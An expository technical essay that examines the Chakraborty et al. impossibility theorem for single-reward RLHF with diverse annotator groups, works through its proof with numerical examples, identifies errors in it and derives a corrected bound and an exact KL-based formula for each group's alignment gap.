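# The impossibility argument against single-reward RLHF under diverse human preferences, and its limits

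## What happens when people who disagree train one reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

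The people who compare responses do not all have the same preferences. Single-reward RLHF, the usual procedure, pools their choices, fits one reward model to them and uses that model to train one language model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that this procedure cannot align a language model with groups whose preferences differ. The significance of that claim depends on what the procedure computes when annotators disagree.

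### The three steps of RLHF

The procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result is a reference policy, where "policy" means the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

Next comes reward modelling. The contractors saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them, and each ranking breaks up into pairwise comparisons. A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt one number, and the aim is to find numbers that predict the comparisons. Doing so takes an assumption about how numbers turn into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

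P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons can determine differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

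Training fits the reward model by minimising the logistic loss, which for a single comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is small when the model had already scored the winner well above the loser and large when it had them the wrong way round. Suppose a share p of annotators choose A over B, and write d for the reward gap between the two. The average loss on that pair is then

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

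The loss has slope σ(d) − p in d, so it is lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = log(p / (1 − p)). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted gap on a single pair is therefore the log-odds of the observed split, regardless of who made which choice.

The last step is policy optimisation. Training changes the language model so that its responses earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

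maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y a response that the policy π produces, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate near the kind of text it was trained on, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both reasons, and they make heavy use of the fact that this objective has an exact solution:

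π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the best available policy is π* itself. A large β leaves the model close to where it started. As β shrinks, the probability piles up on whichever response has the highest reward. Actual training only approximates this optimum, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, but nearly all the theory concerns the optimum.

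Here β is always the weight on the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. Some papers use the symbol differently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) weights the penalty by 1/β, so its optimum contains exp(βr) and a larger β moves the model further from the reference policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), β measures how reliably a user's choices follow that user's own utilities. A survey by Liu and colleagues uses β for both the penalty weight and annotator reliability.

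### Pooling two groups

Now let the annotators fall into groups. Write η(u) for the share of the comparisons that come from group u, and p_u for the chance that a member of that group prefers A to B. The pooled preference is the weighted sum

p(A over B) = Σ η(u) · p_u(A over B)

and this is the p to which the logistic loss fits the reward model. The weights count comparisons and not people. A group that makes up a fifth of a product's users but supplies a twentieth of the labels has a share of 0.05. Ouyang and colleagues were frank about what this meant for InstructGPT, whose training aligned it to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

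In a small example of pooling, one prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Group 1 supplies 80% of the comparisons and has a reward gap of +2 in favour of A. Group 2 supplies the other 20% and has a gap of −2, so it favours B just as strongly. By the Bradley-Terry formula, members of group 1 choose A with probability 0.881 and members of group 2 choose it with probability 0.119. The pooled probability of choosing A is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728, and the fitted reward gap is log(0.728 / 0.272), or 0.99.

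The average of the true gaps is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, which differs from the pooled gap. Pooling averages the probabilities, and because the logistic function is nonlinear, converting that average back to a gap does not give the average gap. The two gaps lead to different policies, and how much the policies differ depends on β.

| Reward used for training | Gap in favour of A | Share of A answers at β = 1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 |
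|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's own | +2 | 0.881 | 0.982 | above 0.999 |
| Group 2's own | −2 | 0.119 | 0.018 | below 0.001 |
| Pooled reward model | +0.99 | 0.728 | 0.878 | above 0.999 |
| Average of the true gaps | +1.2 | 0.769 | 0.917 | above 0.999 |

At β = 1 the trained model answers A about as often as the pool of annotators chose it, a coincidence that depends on the uniform reference policy and this value of β. At β = 0.1 it gives answer B roughly once in 19,000 tries, although 27% of the comparisons went to B. The reward model reflects the split accurately on this one pair, so group 2's answer nearly disappears more because of how strongly the last step amplifies a modest gap than because of the reward model. The fitted gap is also smaller than the average gap, so in this example pooling by logistic loss disadvantages the minority slightly less than averaging everyone's rewards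 would.

Some pipelines discard the split before the reward model is trained. Halpern and colleagues describe prominent systems that take a majority vote among annotators and keep only the winner as the label. With a large panel, A would win practically every vote in the example, leaving almost no trace of group 2's preference in the data.

### Why annotators disagree

The cause of the 0.728 figure can't be determined from the comparisons, because a population of like-minded people, all with a gap of 0.99 and all slightly erratic in their answers, would produce exactly the same ones. Agreement rates don't distinguish the two cases either, since two annotators drawn at random give the same answer about 60% of the time in both. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but we can't tell from that number alone whether the remaining disagreement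 came from careless answers or different preferences. In a more informative test, they trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labelers and checked them on the remaining fifth, where accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. This suggests that the labelers' preferences had a good deal in common, though OpenAI had selected these people with a screening test.

Whether pooling is a mistake depends on why annotators disagree. Some disagreement is plain labelling error, caused by lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or a wrong click. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this noise, and averaging is the right response to it. If everyone has a true gap of +2 and one label in ten flips at random, annotators still appear to choose A 80% of the time, and the fitted gap is 1.42. The reward model understates the strength of the preference but still ranks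 A above B.

Annotators can also disagree because the prompt leaves out context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. Two annotators who imagine different users will pick different responses, even if they agree on what each user should get. The remedy is to add the missing fact to the prompt. One reward model can then score both cases correctly because their prompts differ.

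Disagreement over values is the disagreement that remains when annotators know everything relevant about the user and the request. The impossibility argument needs this kind of disagreement for its full force, though the boundary with missing context is blurred. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) groups noisy judgement, unrecorded circumstances and differing values together as "hidden context", because each affects the label but never reaches the reward model. This is right for the mathematics of the loss function, and an annotator's values can go into the prompt like any other fact. But the reward model then scores responses for a particular kind of person, and whoever deploys one model for everybody still has to decide which kind.

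Some annotators may also have no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places annotations on a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that the question helps to create, to answers with no preference behind them. If much of the data is at the weak end, annotators don't form groups with fixed reward gaps, though assuming they do makes theorems easier to prove.

Disagreement in real comparison data seems to have mixed causes, with less of it due to error than the standard pipeline assumes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that kept individual annotations, and found clear disagreement over which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.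 Prompts with more than one valid reading accounted for 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, for 14% and 24%. The sorting required judgement, and the three authors who did it agreed only moderately. Still, the results count against treating disagreement as just noise. They are much weaker evidence that annotators form stable groups with opposed values, since a person who wants a short answer to one question may want a long one to the next.

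### Four claims to keep apart

Single-reward RLHF pools its annotators' preferences, and people draw several conclusions from this. These conclusions need different assumptions, and proving one does not prove the others.

1. Each group loses relative to its own ideal. At β = 1 in the example, the best policy for group 1 answers A 88% of the time, the best policy for group 2 does so 12% of the time, and both groups get 73%. The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues is a claim of this type.

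2. The pooled reward follows a voting rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning the average chance that an annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. With only two responses, this comes down to which of them wins more of the comparisons, so the example is too small to show anything odd about the rule.

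3. No score reproduces the pooled comparisons. This is false in the example, where a gap of 0.99 reproduces the 0.728 exactly. It can become true with three or more responses, most plainly when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

4. The comparisons do not reveal average welfare, the mean over annotators of what a response is worth to each. The two groups in the example have an average gap of 1.2 and the like-minded population has one of 0.99, yet their anonymous comparisons look the same. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user", and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start from the same gap between choice frequencies and utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues have a hypothetical case in which the gap does real harm. A chatbot advises on college admissions, and most of its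 users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Their comparisons teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them a little and costs the poorer students the information they need to afford college.

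## What does the impossibility theorem say, and how is it proved?

Chakraborty and colleagues presented what they call an impossibility result at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. It gives a minimum for the loss that a group of annotators suffers when it has to share one language model with everyone else. If the group's preferences differ enough from the others', this minimum is above zero, so single-reward RLHF cannot give that group the model that would be best for it.

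The proof has two versions. In the conference text, Chakraborty and colleagues derive the minimum from the average distance between one group's preferences and those of all the groups. Rui Yang and Han Zhao pointed out a bug in the proof of the main lemma, and a revised version replaces the average with a narrower quantity, ε. The definitions and most of the steps are the same in both. This section examines the revised lemma and theorem because they correct the conference text.

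### Diversity and the alignment gap

Chakraborty and colleagues divide the annotators into a finite number of groups. The dataset doesn't have to record who belongs to which. For a prompt x and two responses, p_u is the fraction of group u that prefers the first response to the second. The diversity between group i and group j is the total variation distance between their preferences:

TV(p_i, p_j) = ½ Σ |p_i(z) − p_j(z)|

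Here z ranges over the two possible outcomes of the comparison, so the distance is the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities of a given outcome. It is 0 when the groups have the same probabilities and 1 when they always make opposite choices. In the two-group example, group 1 chooses A with probability 0.881 and group 2 with probability 0.119, so the diversity is 0.762.

Since p_u is a fraction of people, a value of 0.881 means that 88.1% of the group's members prefer A. Members of the same group therefore also disagree, and the reward that suits a group is already an average over its members. The theorem compares one large pool with several smaller pools. It doesn't specify how small the groups should be, except that they can't be single individuals, because a person who always prefers A has p = 1, and no finite reward gap gives a probability of exactly 1 under the Bradley-Terry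 model.

The groups don't have to be cultures or demographic categories either, although Chakraborty and colleagues mostly describe them that way. Their list of reasons for diverse preferences also includes uneven expertise among annotators and prompts with missing context, and the formula is the same for these as for opposed values.

The second definition measures what a group loses. Write r_u for the reward function that fits group u's own comparisons. The value of a policy π to that group is

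F_u(π) = E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the usual RLHF objective with the group's own reward in place of the pooled one. Let π_u* be the policy that makes F_u as large as possible, and π_RLHF the policy that is optimal for the pooled reward. The alignment gap of group u is the difference in value between them:

Align-Gap(u) = F_u(π_u*) − F_u(π_RLHF)

The gap can't be negative, because no policy does better for the group than π_u*. In the two-group example with β = 1, suppose group 2's reward is 2 for answer B and 0 for answer A. Group 2 gets a value of 1.43 from its own best policy and 0.43 from the shared policy, so its gap is 1.00. Group 1's gap is 0.085. Group 2, with 20% of the comparisons, therefore loses nearly twelve times as much from sharing a policy as group 1, with 80%.

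### Lemma 1: the pooled reward is wrong for someone

The proof starts with the reward model and turns to the policy only afterwards. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the reward is linear:

r(x, y) = ⟨φ, ψ(x, y)⟩

The vector ψ(x, y) lists numerical features of the prompt and response, and its norm is at most D. The vector φ contains one weight per feature, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features. Training changes only φ. Each group u has a weight vector φ_u that reproduces its preferences, and training on the pooled data produces the vector φ*. Lemma 1 is about the distance ‖φ* − φ_u‖, the "reward mismatch" of group u.

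Start with the loss. The logistic loss over the whole population equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the pooled preference and the model's prediction. The divergence is zero when the two agree, so the loss reaches its minimum at

p_φ*(z) = Σ η(u) · p_u(z)

where p_φ* is the preference that the fitted reward implies and η(u) is group u's share of the comparisons. This is the result that the two-group example gave for one pair of responses, extended to all pairs. Extending it takes an additional assumption, namely that some φ* fits every pair at once. The proof also assumes unlimited data, so that the weights which training finds are exactly φ* and sampling error plays no part.

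The next step connects preferences to weights. If two weight vectors are close together, they must predict similar choices:

|p_φ(z) − p_φ'(z)| ≤ 4D · ‖φ − φ'‖

A function with this property is called Lipschitz, and its Lipschitz constant, here 4D, limits how fast the output can change. Chakraborty and colleagues get this constant by differentiating the logistic function. The derivative is the product of the difference between the two responses' features, which has length at most 2D, and σ(1 − σ), which they bound by 2. Since σ(1 − σ) never exceeds ¼, they could have used D/2 instead. The constant 4D is still valid, but it makes the final bound eight times weaker than necessary.

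Read in the other direction, the inequality says that different choices require different weights. If group u's preferences lie at some distance from the pooled preference p*, then

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ TV(p_u, p*) / (4D)

The proof must still show that at least one group's preferences differ from the pooled preference, which need not be true of every group. Suppose three groups of equal size choose A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The pooled preference is 0.5, so the middle group gets exactly the reward it would have chosen for itself, yet the conference version of the lemma gives it a positive mismatch.

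The revised proof deals with this by measuring from a second group, j. By the triangle inequality, group u's distance from the pool is at least its distance from group j minus group j's distance from the pool. And because the pool is a weighted average of the groups, group j's distance from it is at most the weighted average of j's distances from each group. Putting these together gives

TV(p_u, p*) ≥ (1 − η(u)) · TV(p_u, p_j) − Σ η(k) · TV(p_k, p_j)

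where the sum runs over all groups k other than u. Now replace every distance in the sum with the largest of them. The shares of the other groups add up to 1 − η(u), which becomes a common factor:

TV(p_u, p*) ≥ (1 − η(u)) · [TV(p_u, p_j) − max TV(p_k, p_j)]

The expression in square brackets is ε. In words, it is how much farther group u lies from group j than the next-farthest group does. Dividing by 4D gives

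**Lemma 1.** ‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D)

The inequality holds for any choice of u and j, but it is useful only when ε is positive, so the choice of groups matters. The proof starts with the two groups that are farthest apart and, for each, finds the distance to the farthest of the remaining groups. The one with the larger distance becomes u, called the minority, and the other becomes j. The proof also assumes that u is the only group at the maximum distance from j, which ensures that ε is positive. With only two groups, there are no remaining groups to compare, so ε is the distance between the two, and the lemma applies to both.

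The term "minority" is misleading because the proof identifies the minority by how far apart the groups' preferences are, regardless of group size. Suppose group X chooses A with probability 0.9, group Y with probability 0.7 and group Z with probability 0.1. X and Z are farthest apart, at 0.8. Z is 0.6 from Y, while X is only 0.2 from Y, so Z is the minority and ε is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If Z supplied 60% of the comparisons and the other two groups 20% each, the pooled preference for A would be 0.38, and the reward model would rank B first, as Z does. Z would still be the minority under the proof's definition, and it would still have a mismatch, because the pooled reward gap in favour of B would be 0.49, compared with 2.20 for Z alone. Group size affects the guaranteed mismatch only through 1 − η(u), which makes the mismatch larger for a smaller group.

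The definition of ε can also make the bound weak for polarised populations. Suppose four equal groups choose A with probabilities 0.90, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.10. They form two opposed camps, and every group is about 0.4 away from the pooled preference of 0.5. But whichever extreme group serves as u, the other group in its camp is almost as far from j, so ε is only 0.01 and the lemma guarantees hardly anything. Merging each camp into one group raises ε to 0.79. The strength of the bound therefore depends on how the population is divided into groups, even when nobody's preferences change.

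If the responses in the two-group example have a single feature, +1 for A and −1 for B, then D = 1, group 1's weight is +1, group 2's is −1, and the pooled weight is 0.49. Group 2's actual mismatch is 1.49, but the lemma guarantees only that it is at least 0.15. Replacing the lemma's constant 4D with the sharper D/2 would raise this bound to 1.22, so most of the gap comes from the 4D.

### Theorem 1: from the reward to the policy

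A wrong reward does harm only when a policy is trained on it. The second half of the proof therefore shows, in four steps, that the mismatch in weights carries over to the policy's alignment gap.

1. The objective F_u is strongly concave, meaning that it falls away from its maximum at least as fast as a parabola does. Chakraborty and colleagues take the curvature of that parabola to be 1, which gives Align-Gap(u) ≥ ½ ‖π_RLHF − π_u*‖². A shared policy far from the group's best one must be noticeably worse for the group.

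2. They then replace probabilities with logarithms of probabilities. Suppose every policy gives every response a probability of at least c. The logarithm is steepest near zero, and staying above c limits its slope to L = 1/c. Using L as the Lipschitz constant, they arrive at Align-Gap(u) ≥ (1/2L) · ‖log π_RLHF − log π_u*‖².

3. The optimal policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so its logarithm contains r/β. Subtracting the logarithms of the two policies removes the reference policy, and the proof keeps only the difference in reward divided by β. The result is Align-Gap(u) ≥ (1/2Lβ²) · ‖r_φ* − r_φu‖².

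4. Because the reward is linear, a difference in rewards is a difference in weights multiplied by the features. Let Ψ be the feature matrix, with one row for each combination of prompt and response, and λ the smallest eigenvalue of ΨᵀΨ. Then the squared difference in rewards is at least λ times the squared difference in weights. With an extra factor of ½ that the proof introduces at this point, Align-Gap(u) ≥ (λ/4Lβ²) · ‖φ* − φ_u‖².

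Lemma 1 supplies a minimum for the last factor. Its 4D becomes 16D² on squaring, and 4 times 16 makes the 64 in the final statement:

**Theorem 1.** Align-Gap(u) ≥ [λ / (64β²L)] · ε(1 − η(u)) / D²

The squaring should also have applied to ε(1 − η(u)), and this is one of several slips in the published argument.

Taken at face value, the bound is larger when the group is more distinctive (a larger ε) and when it supplies fewer of the comparisons (a smaller η(u)). The eigenvalue λ reflects whether different weight vectors produce different rewards. If some change in the weights leaves every reward unchanged, both λ and the bound are zero.

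β affects the guaranteed gap in two ways. The formula has β² in the denominator, so a weaker penalty would make the guaranteed gap much bigger if L stayed fixed. But L also depends on β, because a weaker penalty lets the policies become more extreme and pushes the smallest probability c towards zero. This second effect can outweigh the first. In the two-group example, λ is 2, and at β = 1 the smallest probability is 0.119. The theorem then guarantees group 2 a gap of at least 0.0023, while its actual gap is 1.00. At β = 0.1, the actual gap grows to about 2.0, but the guaranteed gap falls to about four billionths. The formula can therefore establish that there is a gap, but it is useless for estimating its size.

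### The premises

The statement of the theorem mentions only some of what the proof uses. The table lists the rest as well.

| Premise | Does the paper state it? | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators form a fixed, finite set of groups | Yes | The definition of diversity, and the weighted sum that makes up the pooled preference |
| Each group's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model | Only for preferences in general | Lemma 1, where the weights φ_u stand in for group u's preferences |
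| The reward is linear in features of length at most D | Yes, with the linear form in the appendix | The Lipschitz constant 4D, and again where λ links rewards to weights |
| One reward fits the pooled preference exactly on every pair | No | The minimum of the logistic loss |
| The data are unlimited | Yes, in the proof | Lemma 1, where the trained weights become φ* |
| The reward model has no information about the annotator | No | The logistic loss, which sees only the prompt and the responses |
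| One group is farther from group j than any other | Yes, in the revised proof | The choice of u, which makes ε positive |
| The features distinguish all weight vectors, so that λ is above zero | No | The step from rewards to weights in Theorem 1 |
| Training finds the exact optimum | Yes, through the definition of π_RLHF | The closed-form policy |
| Every response has probability at least c | Yes, in the proof | The constant L |
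| All groups get one policy | Yes, as the aim | The definition of the alignment gap |

The theorem assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, which both favour RLHF. If there is a gap even under these conditions, collecting more labels of the same kind or training for longer won't close it.

Two other premises matter more than their place in the proof suggests. The first is that one reward fits the pool exactly. This is safe for a single pair of responses but doubtful for a large collection of them, because a weighted sum of logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Even if every group follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the pool usually won't. The second premise is that the reward model doesn't know which group each annotator belongs to. If it received that information as an input, it could learn φ_u for every group, and Lemma 1 would not apply, even though the groups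 would disagree just as much.

### What the authors conclude

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that it is "not possible to align diverse human preferences with a single reward RLHF". They attribute the mismatch to how distinct a group's preferences are and how much weight the group has in the pool. To their knowledge, the result was the first of its kind in the RLHF literature, and they say their findings extend to reinforcement learning in general. They support the result with experiments on a small language model, GPT-2, and a larger one, Tulu2-7B.

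The proof uses "not possible" in a narrow sense. A model is aligned with a group only if the alignment gap is zero, meaning the group gets the exact policy it would get if nobody else's preferences counted. Under the theorem, at least one group does not get that policy, but its gap could be anywhere from too small for anyone in the group to notice to disastrous.

The paper's wording is often stronger than the theorem. In a diagram of the problem, single-reward RLHF is described as "completely ignoring" the minority, which would require an upper limit on the minority's influence, and the theorem contains none. The paper also includes the claim that high diversity "inevitably leads to a greater alignment gap". In the theorem, only the minimum gap rises with ε, and a population with a higher minimum can still have a smaller actual gap than another. A small group that agrees with everyone else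 has no gap, although the paper's remarks on the theorem suggest that being small is enough by mentioning distinctive preferences or minority status as alternatives.

According to the MaxMin-RLHF paper, learning a separate reward for each group removes the mismatch in Lemma 1 but doesn't solve the whole problem, because the goal is still a single language model. The paper's proposed method, also called MaxMin-RLHF, trains that model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

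## Does the proof hold, and what survives if it is repaired?

Theorem 1 correctly states that at least one group loses when groups disagree. But the published formula for the size of the loss is wrong, and for some populations the minimum loss it gives is larger than the group's actual loss. An exact formula takes two lines to derive and needs fewer assumptions than the theorem.

### The mistake in the first version

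The bug that Yang and Zhao found is in the February 2024 preprint. The version Chakraborty and colleagues published in the ICML proceedings that July contains the repaired lemma and an acknowledgment thanking them.

At this point the proof has to show that group u's preference p_u lies some distance from the pooled preference p*. The preprint equated that distance with the average distance between group u and each group in the pool:

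TV(p_u, p*) = Σ η(k) · TV(p_u, p_k)

The derivation leaves out the absolute-value bars in the definition of total variation distance. Without them, the sums can be rearranged freely, but they always equal zero, because whatever probability one outcome of a comparison gains, the other loses. With the bars restored, the triangle inequality gives only an upper bound on the left-hand side where the preprint claims equality, and the proof needs a lower bound.

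Suppose three groups of equal size prefer A with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The middle group's preference matches the pool's, so its true reward mismatch is zero. But its average distance from the three groups is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2, so for features of length at most 1, the preprint's lemma implies a mismatch of at least 0.1.

The preprint's equation does hold when all the other groups lie on the same side of group u, which is always the case with only two groups. The mistake therefore doesn't affect the paper's GPT-2 experiment, which has one majority group and one minority group.

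The repaired lemma handles the three groups correctly. Measured from the group at 0.8, the group at 0.2 is 0.6 away and the next-farthest group is 0.3 away, so ε is 0.3. The lemma then puts the group at 0.2 at least ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.2 from the pool, and the true distance is 0.3. The same calculation works for the group at 0.8. For the middle group, ε is negative whichever group serves as j, so the lemma gives no useful bound, and the claim now covers only the outlying groups instead of every group. Chakraborty and colleagues state explicitly that a positive value for a single pair of groups is enough for an impossibility result.

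A simpler repair was available. Write p_rest for the average preference of all the groups other than u, weighted by their shares. The pooled preference is η(u) · p_u + (1 − η(u)) · p_rest, and subtracting it from p_u gives

p_u − p* = (1 − η(u)) · (p_u − p_rest)

This equation is exact and doesn't require choosing a second group j. For four equal groups at 0.90, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.10, the repaired lemma guarantees only that the first group is at least 0.0075 from the pool, while the equation gives the true distance of 0.40. It also covers more groups. Deviations from an average cancel out, so if one group differs from the pool, at least one other group does too.

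### Checking the other steps

The acknowledgement thanking Yang and Zhao seems to be the only public record of an error in the proof. Later papers cite the theorem or criticise the accompanying method, MaxMin-RLHF. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) lists the theorem among earlier impossibility results without questioning the argument. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) criticises the method for performing badly when some groups supply much less data than others. The objections below therefore come from working through the appendix, not from a published critique, and most include a small numerical case that anyone can check.

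The lemma about the logistic loss still holds, despite errors in its proof. The proof contains a wrong sign and a remark that the loss is lowest when the model's divergence from every group is zero, which is impossible if the groups disagree. The minimum is still at the pooled preference because the irreducible part of the loss doesn't depend on the reward model.

The chain of inequalities from the reward to the policy is in worse shape. It starts from the strong concavity of F_u, the group's own objective, and takes the curvature to be 1. The reward enters F_u linearly, so all the curvature comes from the KL penalty, and the penalty has weight β. The first inequality should therefore read

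Align-Gap(u) ≥ (β/2) · ‖π_RLHF − π_u*‖²

The missing β matters when the penalty is weak. Suppose β is 0.1 and a group is indifferent between A and B. Its best policy gives each answer half the time, but the shared model answers A 60% of the time. The group's true loss is 0.0020, while the published inequality implies a loss of at least 0.010.

Next, the proof replaces probabilities with their logarithms, using the Lipschitz constant L = 1/c. The inequality contains squared distances, so the constant should become L², and the proof has L. This slip turns out to be harmless, because there is another route to the same place. Compare the KL divergence with the log-probabilities one response at a time. Each response contributes at least half its squared log-ratio, multiplied by the smaller of its two probabilities, and that probability is at least c. Adding up the responses gives

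Align-Gap(u) ≥ (β/2L) · ‖log π_RLHF − log π_u*‖²

which is the published inequality with the missing β restored.

The third slip is in the handling of the normalising constant Z(x). Because Z(x) depends on the reward, subtracting one log-policy from another leaves a difference between two log Z(x) terms, which the proof drops. Adding 5 to every reward, for example, leaves the policy unchanged because log Z(x) absorbs the shift, yet the published inequality implies that the group has lost something. The fix is to measure each response's features relative to the average over all responses to the same prompt, and to compute the eigenvalue λ from these centred features.

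The most damaging slip comes where the proof inserts Lemma 1 into the theorem and omits the square on ε(1 − η(u)). The preprint's proof ended with a squared distance but its theorem had none, and the published version omits the square from both. Since ε(1 − η(u)) is at most 1, omitting the square makes the guaranteed loss too large, and when the groups nearly agree it makes the theorem false. If the two groups in the 80:20 example have reward gaps of +0.01 and −0.01, they choose A 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. At β = 1, Theorem 1 then guarantees the smaller group a loss of at least 0.000062, but its actual loss is 0.000032.

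Groups this close would barely differ in practice, so the failure at β = 1 matters mostly in principle. With a weaker penalty, the failure occurs even when the groups agree less. At β = 0.1, if the groups choose A 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, the guaranteed loss is 0.034 but the actual loss is only 0.031.

Another problem appears only with more than one prompt. The alignment gap is an average over prompts, but the feature matrix gains rows with every prompt, so λ keeps growing as prompts are added. If the original two-group example, with its gaps of +2 and −2, is copied onto 500 equally likely prompts, Group 2's true gap stays at 1.00, but the published minimum rises from 0.0023 to 1.13, above the true gap. Averaging over prompts when computing λ fixes this.

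With all these corrections, and with the sharper constant D/2 in place of 4D, the theorem becomes

Align-Gap(u) ≥ (2λ / βL) · TV(p_u, p*)² / D²

where λ now comes from the centred and averaged features. This version is true under the theorem's other premises. It is close to exact for groups that nearly agree, giving 0.0000318 in the case where the actual loss is 0.000032. It also contains 1/β where the published formula has 1/β².

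### An exact formula for the loss

None of this machinery is necessary to show that a group loses. The rearrangement that yields the optimal policy, applied to group u's own reward, gives

F_u(π) = β · E[log Z_u(x)] − β · E[KL(π ‖ π_u*)]

with both averages taken over prompts. At the group's best policy the divergence is zero. Subtracting the value of the shared policy from the value of the best one therefore leaves

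Align-Gap(u) = β · E[KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_u*)]

The group's loss is β times the divergence between the policy it gets and the policy it would have chosen.

The identity is not new. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states it as a lemma for a general reward, with a short proof and credit to 2022 work by O'Donoghue. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses it as the first step of a longer analysis. Neither passage is about groups of annotators, but the only change needed is to replace the reward with r_u. *Which Pairs to Compare* also shows that the curvature of the loss near the best policy is β times the Fisher information, a measure of how quickly a model's output distribution changes with its parameters. This result independently supports the factor of β that is missing from the published proof.

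A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This follows from Gibbs' inequality, which Rafailov and colleagues use to show that the optimal policy is unique. The shared policy and the group's best policy are identical when the pooled reward and the group's reward differ only by a constant for each prompt. If the difference between the rewards on some prompt varies across responses the reference policy can produce, the group has a positive gap. This result doesn't require linear rewards, features that distinguish all weight vectors, or a smallest probability c.

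If one reward fits the pooled preference exactly, as the original theorem assumes, then the equation for p_u − p* implies that a group has a positive gap unless its preference on every pair of responses equals the average preference of all the other groups. If the groups disagree on even one pair, at least two of them have a positive gap. This is stronger than the published conclusion, which covers only groups with a positive ε.

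The same identity also limits how bad things can get, which Theorem 1 never did. Write Δ for the group's reward minus the pooled reward. The group's best policy is the shared policy reweighted by exp(Δ/β), so

Align-Gap(u) = β · log E[exp(Δ/β)] − E[Δ]

for a single prompt, where the averages are over the shared model's responses. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives a maximum of s²/(8β), where s is the difference between the largest and smallest values of Δ. In the two-group example at β = 1, s is 2.99 for group 2 and the maximum is 1.12, not far above the true gap of 1.00. Halving the mismatch divides this maximum by four. A group whose reward is close to the pooled one therefore loses very little, unless β is tiny.

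The identity contains no reference to how the shared policy came about, so it applies to one trained without any reward model at all.

### How far the bound falls short

For the two-group example, the identity gives exact gaps to compare with the theorem's minimum. Replacing the features +1 and −1 with +½ and −½ would change nothing, because λ and D² shrink by the same factor.

| β | Group 1's actual gap | Group 2's actual gap | Published minimum for group 2 | Corrected minimum for group 2 |
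|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.11 | 0.000086 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 1.00 | 0.0023 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 1.58 | 0.0014 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 2.00 | 0.000000004 | 0.00000003 |

At β = 10 the penalty keeps every policy near the reference model, so neither group could have gained much from a model of its own. As β falls, group 2's loss rises towards 2, the full difference between its preferred answer and the other. Group 1's loss first rises and then falls almost to zero, because at β = 0.1 the shared model and group 1's best model both answer A nearly every time.

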